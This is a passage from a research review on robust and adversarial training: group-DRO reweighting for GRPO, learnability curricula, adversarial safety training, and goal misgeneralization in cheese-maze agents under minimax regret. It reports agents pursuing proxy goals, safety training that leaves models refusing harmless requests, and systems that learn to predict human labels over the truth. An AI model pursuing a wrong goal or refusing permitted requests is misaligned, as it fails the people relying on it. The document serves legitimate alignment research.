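Prompt-GDRO raised pass@8 on the three models by 9.74%, 13.13% and 8.96% in relative terms, or between 5 and 7.5 percentage points. Rollout-GDRO did about as well without reweighting any problems. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint and have no margins of error, but both methods improved pass@8 at every model size.

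The benchmark scores are averages, so they don't show whether the worst group improved. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The simpler form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread its weight over about 24.

### Which end of the scale is hard

The paper defines the bottom bin as the problems with the lowest pass@8, which are the hardest. Some of its captions imply the reverse. One calls the top bins the hardest, and another describes the bottom bin as solved. The training records support the definition, since problems moved to higher bins as the models improved. The smallest model still had about 45% of the problems in the bottom bin at the last snapshot, while the largest had almost none there by step 430.

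By Panaganti and colleagues' own definition, Rollout-GDRO therefore appears to move attempts from problems the model almost never solves to ones it solves more often, although they describe it as moving attempts from solved problems to hard ones.

They also report that the 4-billion-parameter model at one point spent over 80% of its attempts on the top five bins, which held less than 20% of the problems. But if every problem gets at least two attempts and the average is four, a fifth of the problems can receive at most 60% of the attempts. The 80% figure would make sense if the calculation weighted every bin equally, regardless of how many problems it held. With five bins at 12 attempts per problem and five at 2, the top five would then account for 86%.

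Problems in the upper bins can still be hard, since pass@8 needs only one success in eight attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@8 is $1-(1-p)^8$. A problem in the bottom bin has a success rate below 1.3% per attempt. Late in training, Prompt-GDRO put most of its weight on the bins from 60% to 90%, where only 11% to 25% of single attempts succeed. The top bin covers per-attempt success rates from 25% to 100%, so it mixes problems the model solves half the time with ones it solves almost every time.

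### What the adversary maximizes

Group DRO assumes that a high loss means poor performance. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out that this isn't true of GRPO, whose loss can be zero both when every answer is wrong and when every answer is right. An adversary therefore can't use this loss alone to distinguish the two cases.

The loss that Panaganti and colleagues define has the same flaw, which also affects partly solved problems. Advantages on any problem add up to zero, as in the example with one correct answer (1.73 − 3 × 0.58 ≈ 0), so until the model changes, its loss on every problem is only the small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Differences in loss between bins can come from that penalty, or from updates made since the model wrote its answers, but neither directly measures how badly the model does.

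Dividing by a bin's share of the batch could matter more. If two bins have the same positive loss but hold 2% and 40% of the batch, the division makes the smaller bin's loss 20 times the larger bin's. This would fit the weights that Panaganti and colleagues observed, which were higher for the upper bins early in training, when few problems had reached them. The difference shrank as problems moved up, and for the largest model it eventually reversed slightly. An adversary that tracked the most learnable problems could produce a similar pattern, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

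Even an adversary that measured failure correctly couldn't make GRPO learn from an impossible problem, because a weight of 15 times an advantage of zero is still zero. A problem contributes only if its answers include both successes and failures. With four attempts, the chance of such a mixture is $1-p^4-(1-p)^4$:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixture |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4% |
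| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 100% | 0% |

With only two attempts, the chance would be $2p(1-p)$, twice the learnability. GRPO therefore favors learnable problems even before an adversary sets any weights. In practice, this makes Prompt-GDRO closer to learnability sampling than to worst-case training, though its weights seem to favor somewhat harder problems than learnability sampling would.

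This filter offers some protection against outliers. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, a model that consistently finds the true answer is marked wrong every time, so the filter excludes the problem and the model doesn't learn from the bad key. But if one of its four answers happens to match the wrong key, GRPO reinforces that answer, and a high bin weight makes the error worse. The filter also excludes solvable problems that the model has never solved, which may be the ones a developer most wants to cover.

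### Learnability sampling for language models

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects problems directly by learnability, treating each question as a level. At every training step, the method draws a pool of questions, usually four times as many as it needs, and makes eight attempts at each. It then trains only on the questions with the highest learnability.

They also give a theoretical reason for this choice. For a small gradient step, the improvement in expected reward is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Under an assumption about correlations within an answer, they proved that

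$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2 \le C\, p(1-p),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward on a question and $C$ depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to its parameters. A question with learnability near zero can therefore produce little improvement. The bound doesn't show that high learnability produces a lot. It also doesn't cover standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $p(1-p)$. Foster and colleagues note that several attempts to replicate a well-known reasoning model worked better without that division.

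In five comparisons covering three learning algorithms, the method raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. It reached the baseline's best result in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. In one setup, the extra attempts lengthened a step from 220 to 280 seconds. The increase was limited because generating answers is much faster than training on them.

Selecting questions better didn't stop the model from memorizing them. On a set of school mathematics questions, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. Keeping a buffer of learnable questions and refreshing it only occasionally, as sampling for learnability (SFL) does with mazes, caused severe overfitting. The method also barely improved a model that had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Foster and colleagues note that learnability scores are too high for questions about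 coin tosses, as they are for the ambiguous mazes.

Learnability sampling tends to skip very difficult questions, as it does very difficult levels. Prompt-GDRO keeps these questions in training and can strengthen the update when an attempt at one succeeds.

### Rewards instead of losses

Ramesh and colleagues avoid the ambiguous loss by updating the group weights according to reward. Their groups are whole tasks, such as arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and finding the rule behind a pattern, so each group contains the same kind of problem throughout training. In a strict worst-case version, almost all the weight went to whichever task was doing worst, and the model trained little on the others. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also account for how fast each task is improving, so some weight can shift from a weak but improving task to one that has stalled.

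GRPO can still undo these weights, because a problem gives no training signal when all its answers receive the same reward. Suppose two tasks each make up half of a batch, but this happens for 80% of the problems in the first task and 20% in the second. Only a fifth of the problems that give a signal then come from the first task. To correct this, the method discards problems with no signal and draws replacements until the remaining problems match the intended shares.

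On nine tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a worst-task accuracy 16 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems with no signal but doesn't control each task's share. Putting more emphasis on the worst task raised its accuracy but lowered the average. This tradeoff is easier to see here than in the Prompt-GDRO results because the tasks stay the same.

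By contrast, *Actor-Curator* (2026) adapts which problems it uses during training but aims to maximize expected reward over a fixed distribution. An adaptive curriculum therefore does not need a worst-case objective.

### Generating harder problems

These methods all choose from existing problems. *Frontier Learning* instead varies the settings of a problem generator, and its results suggest that this can matter more than how an adversary ranks existing problems. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter model had to calculate exact probabilities for rolls of several dice. The number of dice and the number of faces controlled the difficulty. Test accuracy after 500 training steps was as follows.

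| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Domain randomization | 23.4% |
| DAPO | 25.4% |
| Prioritized level replay (PLR) on a fixed set of levels | 31.2% |
| PLR with new random levels | 33.5% |
| Uniform sampling with small changes to existing levels | 47.1% |
| PLR with small changes to existing levels | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

PLR used the same regret score as the full method, so the score alone doesn't explain the difference in their performance. Adding random new levels helped little, but editing existing levels, as in ACCEL, helped a lot. Using regret to choose which levels to edit helped further. The gains were smaller on other tasks. On an arithmetic puzzle, for example, accuracy after 200 steps was 50.9%, compared with 44.7% for the best alternative.

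The regret score also favors harder problems than learnability does. With eight attempts, its expected value is highest at a success rate of about 26%, compared with 50% for learnability. Both scores are zero if every attempt fails, but editing levels partly avoids this by approaching hard problems through slightly easier ones.

### Groups of people

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO to people's preferences. Its method is also called GRPO but is unrelated to the algorithm above. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one relatively more likely. The groups are sets of people, for instance from different countries, and the adversary raises the weight of the groups whose preferences the model fits worst.

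Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. A model that can't tell who is asking minimizes its average loss by giving A an 80% chance of being preferred. Its loss is then 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Minimizing the worse of the two losses instead gives A a 50% chance, with a loss of 0.69 for both groups, but the model then expresses no preference. Ramesh and colleagues therefore include the group in the prompt, so that the model can learn different answers for different people. On survey data from several groups, their method improved the fit for the worst-off groups and made losses more equal across groups.

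Unlike GRPO's loss, this loss measures how well the model fits each group. But it would stay high for a group whose members disagree with each other, so the adversary would keep favoring that group, as it does with noisy data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case objective can be too conservative and also offer a compromise between it and the average objective.

### Safety training

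Worst-case weights can also help a model resist prompts designed to make it misbehave. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) modifies methods that train on artificially altered harmful requests. It replaces the average loss with the worst case over a Kullback-Leibler ball, so the requests that the model handles worst get more weight. On one model, this reduced the average attack success rate from 44% to 21%.

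The method can also make a model refuse too much. On another model, one version blocked every attack in the test but gave helpful answers to only 65% of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has a low loss on every harmful request, so training on the worst case among harmful requests alone doesn't discourage this. The method relies on a separate term for usefulness, which evidently wasn't strong enough here. A version that recalculated the strength of the reweighting at every step kept the model nearly as useful as before, but reduced successful attacks only from 6.25% to 4.5%.

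An adversary that weights individual requests may also miss a pattern across groups. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested 14 language models with the same kinds of attack aimed at different populations. Within a single model, the rate of successful defense varied by up to 42% depending on the population. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on preference data chosen to address the gap. The improvement carried over to populations absent from the training data, which suggests that developers can protect more groups without listing every one in advance.

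## Cheese mazes: rare situations that reveal the wrong goal

A model that neglects a rare group of photographs does badly on that group. In reinforcement learning, rare levels can also determine which goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this with a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese. In nearly all of its training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that runs to the corner earns almost the full reward. The goals "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to different behavior only in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

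### Correct rewards and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this problem from two others. In specification gaming, the agent exploits a fault in the reward the developer wrote, whereas goal misgeneralization can occur even if every reward in training is correct. In a capability failure, the agent stops behaving sensibly in new situations, rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal. "Goal" here describes behavior, and the definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

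In one example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When that bot was replaced by one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new bot too. It skillfully avoided obstacles but kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When the agent's view was upside down, it only got stuck. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earned 0 or 1, while following the wrong bot led to a large negative total.

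*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known demonstration, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses to explain goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But they knew which levels to add, and they didn't test shares between 0 and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether an adversary could find such levels without anyone naming the wrong goal in advance, and how rare the levels could be.

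### Levels that distinguish two goals

Their definitions compare a true goal with a proxy goal, a different reward function that leads to similar behavior during most of training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible.

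If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the maze is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach it, the mouse could go to the corner and stay there, earning no reward while the best policy earns nearly 1. If walls seal off the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing because no policy can earn any reward.

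A mouse on its way to the corner may run over the cheese by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins at the right-hand end still got the coin in 59% of levels with random coin positions, possibly by accident. A success rate on levels that separate the target from the wrong goal therefore means little without the rate for an agent that ignores the target. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues also measured how often their agent would hit an invisible coin.

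Let $\alpha$ be the share of $C$-distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share after deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

### Average return tolerates the wrong goal

Because training never finds exactly the best policy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may end at any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best, where returns lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal after deployment and falls short of the best true return there by more than $\beta C$.

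The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy goal on every level and, on distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than $C$. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 on any other level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance. If 90% of levels after deployment are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, it loses more than 0.45 on average.

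The theorem shows only that training could end at this policy. The best policy is also within the tolerance, and which one training produces depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Raising $\alpha$ above $\varepsilon$ isn't always enough. At $\alpha$ = 0.02, a policy that loses 0.3 on each distinguishing level loses only 0.006 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.01.

### Minimax regret rules it out

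The second theorem applies the same tolerance to the largest regret. Training may now end at any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that every such policy has a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best after deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. The argument has three steps:

1. The agent sees the whole level, so one policy can behave optimally on all of them. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
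2. A policy within the tolerance has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution of levels the adversary could choose.
3. The deployment distribution is one of these, so the regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.

A mouse that sits in the corner has a regret near 1 on a distinguishing maze, far above 0.01. The adversary can choose such mazes every time, so it doesn't matter how rare they were in the original training distribution. If the adversary only comes within $\eta$ of the largest regret, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \eta$. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible distribution has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

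The theorems differ partly because $\varepsilon$ measures a different loss in each. If the average loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the loss on distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. Average training with $\alpha$ = 0.001 would therefore give the same protection on those levels if its tolerance were 0.00001 instead of 0.01. The theorems don't show what tolerance either kind of training reaches in practice. The practical argument for an adversary is that it makes the failures common in training, so correcting them doesn't require a thousandfold gain in precision.

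The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, because of the regret stagnation that Beukman and colleagues described. If ambiguous levels keep the worst-case regret at 0.3, a policy with a regret of 0.31 on unambiguous deployment levels is still within the tolerance, so it may still pursue the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using a refinement like ReMiDi to fix this.

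### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three tasks in mazes of 13 × 13 squares.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
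| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, picking up every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but with ten keys and three chests, collecting most of them wastes time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1 and also tried 0 and 1. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods, robust prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL, a replay method that also edits levels. The regret-based methods used either estimated or exact regret. Estimated regret was the highest return the agent had earned on a level minus its current average return there. Exact regret subtracted the same average from the best possible return. Computing the best possible return requires only a shortest path in the cheese tasks, while for Keys and Chests they compared 21,600 orders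 of collecting keys and chests.

Domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels to teach the intended goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. For comparison, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. When training included fewer distinguishing levels, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, going to the corner or the dish or carrying more keys than they could use.

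The regret-based methods worked at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked at 1%, and some worked well below that. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. A cheese task ran for 200 million steps in attempts of up to 128 steps, so at the lowest share ACCEL would have drawn about 1.6 million random mazes, of which only about 16 had the cheese away from the corner. ACCEL can keep such a maze and make many variants with different walls, whereas PLR can only replay the mazes it has drawn.

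Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded which levels the adversaries chose. With one exception in Keys and Chests, distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the adversary's choices than of the training distribution. This supports the explanation in the second theorem. But $\alpha$ mattered in practice, although the theorem implies that it shouldn't. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the adversaries found fewer of them, and the weaker methods began to fail.

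Average scores can also hide failures in particular places. For one maze, the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions and tested an agent from a single training run of each method. Agents trained with the better methods found the cheese in more positions, but still missed it in some.

Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish at $\alpha$ = 0.001, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, as the first theorem would suggest if more training lowers $\varepsilon$. At smaller values of $\alpha$, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

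The thresholds of 1% and 10% depend on how easily the agent learns each feature. The agent sees a maze as a stack of grids. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers marked the dish in six of these grids and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish in only one grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small values of $\alpha$. A developer who doesn't know which features a network finds easy therefore can't predict how many distinguishing levels are enough.

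### Regret estimates that miss the wrong goal

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimate is useful only if the agent has done well on the level at least once. A mouse wandering through a maze will sometimes reach the cheese, and from then on the estimate reflects what was possible. An agent collecting ten keys is much less likely to open three chests quickly by chance.

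Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.8, the agent has never earned more than 1.0, and it now earns 0.9. Its true regret is 1.9, but the estimate based on its own best return is 0.1, so the adversary passes over the level. ACCEL also fills its buffer with variants of the levels it wrongly selected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this ability to create variants is why the bad estimates misled ACCEL even more than PLR.

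Regret estimates also tracked regret poorly in the JaxNav robot simulation, but the problem is worse here. The more consistently an agent pursues the wrong goal, the less often it behaves correctly by chance, and the lower its estimated regret will be. These estimates may therefore fail when the wrong goal is most firmly established. One alternative is to train a separate agent to show what is achievable, as PAIRED does, although that agent could learn the same wrong goal.

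### Adversaries that minimize return

Adversaries that minimize return tend to choose unsolvable levels, which can also leave a wrong goal in place. If the set contains a maze with no path to the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so this measure can't distinguish a mouse that always runs to the corner from one that seeks the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by replacing the regret score in PLR and ACCEL with the negative of the agent's return. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable for most values of $\alpha$, while only about 18% of random mazes with the cheese in the corner are unsolvable. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. These results are evidence that training broke down, but they don't show whether a milder return-minimizing adversary would leave the agent with the wrong goal.

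### Creating levels that training never included

At $\alpha$ = 0, the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, so PLR can't find any, and neither can ACCEL if its edits only change the walls and the mouse's starting square. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels whatever the value of $\alpha$, and it could prevent misgeneralization even at $\alpha$ = 0.

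The designers did not have to specify that the corner was a proxy goal, but they did have to make the cheese's position a free parameter and write an edit that moves it often enough. In another version, an edit that placed the cheese outside the corner only with probability $\alpha$ worked less well than edits that left the cheese where it was, because most of the edited copies of a distinguishing maze had the cheese back in the corner.

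An adversary may not need levels that place the cheese in every possible position. In a further test, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, while the test mazes placed it anywhere. The regret-based methods chose these levels more often, and in some cases their agents learned to find the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did poorly for every size of region. In a similar test, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within such a region in all the training mazes, and their agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

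### Correct rewards in rare cases

Regret is measured with the developer's reward function, so a mistake in that function changes which mazes the adversary looks for. Suppose the function checks whether the mouse has reached the corner instead of the cheese. The mistake has no effect in ordinary mazes. But in a distinguishing maze, a mouse that goes to the cheese has high regret, so the adversary will seek out such mazes, and training on them will remove the right behavior, faster if the adversary is better at finding them.

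The reward is hardest to get right when people can't judge the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an AI system that trains on labels that are always correct. The system may learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ when the engineer would be mistaken. Adding one of these distinguishing cases to training requires a correct label, which the engineer can't supply without help. An adversary could generate any number of such cases, but the labels would be no easier to obtain.

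### Levels outside the set

The second theorem covers every distribution over the levels in the set, but no distribution that includes other levels. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. In training, the goal's color and shape had never varied separately. Similarly, a mouse trained on yellow cheese in every possible position could have zero regret on the whole set and still be looking for yellow things rather than cheese.

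An agent's behavior in such cases depends on its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach objects of a given shape and color. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had one goal followed by another. Each agent then chose between objects in 276 pairs. In about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

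Shape influenced these agents more than color did, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so a result from one set of mazes may not carry over to another. The agents also still placed some value on features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't include them. Brown and Young didn't use an adversary, but their results suggest that levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may work less well if they appear only after the agent has learned the wrong goal.

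*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats the gap between known and unknown situations as a statistical problem. It expresses what a developer wants as many separate requirements, each with its own loss, data distribution and acceptable limit. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. Because each requirement has its own limit, better imitation on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting an obstacle.

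Their algorithm raises the weight of violated requirements with the same multiplicative rule as group DRO, and it produces a random mixture of models. They proved that the mixture meets every training requirement if some single model could meet them all by some margin and if the learner can nearly solve each weighted problem. In general, it is not known whether the mixture also meets requirements that weren't in training.

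A developer can check this on fresh requirements. By their bound, if losses lie between 0 and 1, testing 600 randomly drawn requirements with 35 examples each is enough to ensure that a model that violates more than 1% of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. But if the model fails only on requirements that reveal a wrong goal, and these make up 0.1% of the distribution, there is about a 55% chance that none of them is among the 600. Random tests thus miss rare situations for the same reason that random training does, and they can't include requirements that nobody thought to put in the distribution.

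### Regret and harm

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a different objection to regret and lists Abdel Sadek and colleagues among those who use it. Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy, so it can't distinguish an agent that does harm from one that helps less than it could.

Suppose the best achievable value is 1.0 in two situations. In the first, the value would be 0.9 without the agent, and the agent lowers it to 0.7. In the second, the value would be 0.2 without the agent, and the agent raises it to 0.6. The regrets are 0.3 and 0.4, so an adversary that maximizes regret would train the agent on the second situation, where it is already helping.

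Marklund and colleagues propose measuring performance relative to what they call the baseline, the value without any agent. They judge how serious a loss is by comparing it with the drop from the baseline to a world arranged without regard to human preferences. If that world had a value of 0, the 0.2 lost to the harmful agent would be 22% of the full drop of 0.9.

The objection matters less if training achieves the minimax-regret guarantee. If an agent can leave things alone and its regret is at most 0.01 everywhere, it can't make anything worse by more than 0.01. The objection matters more when training falls short of the guarantee, as it often did in the grid worlds, because the adversary's choice of levels then determines which failures training corrects first. The cheese tasks can't show how much difference this would make, since a mouse that runs to the wrong place earns zero, the same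 as one that never moves.
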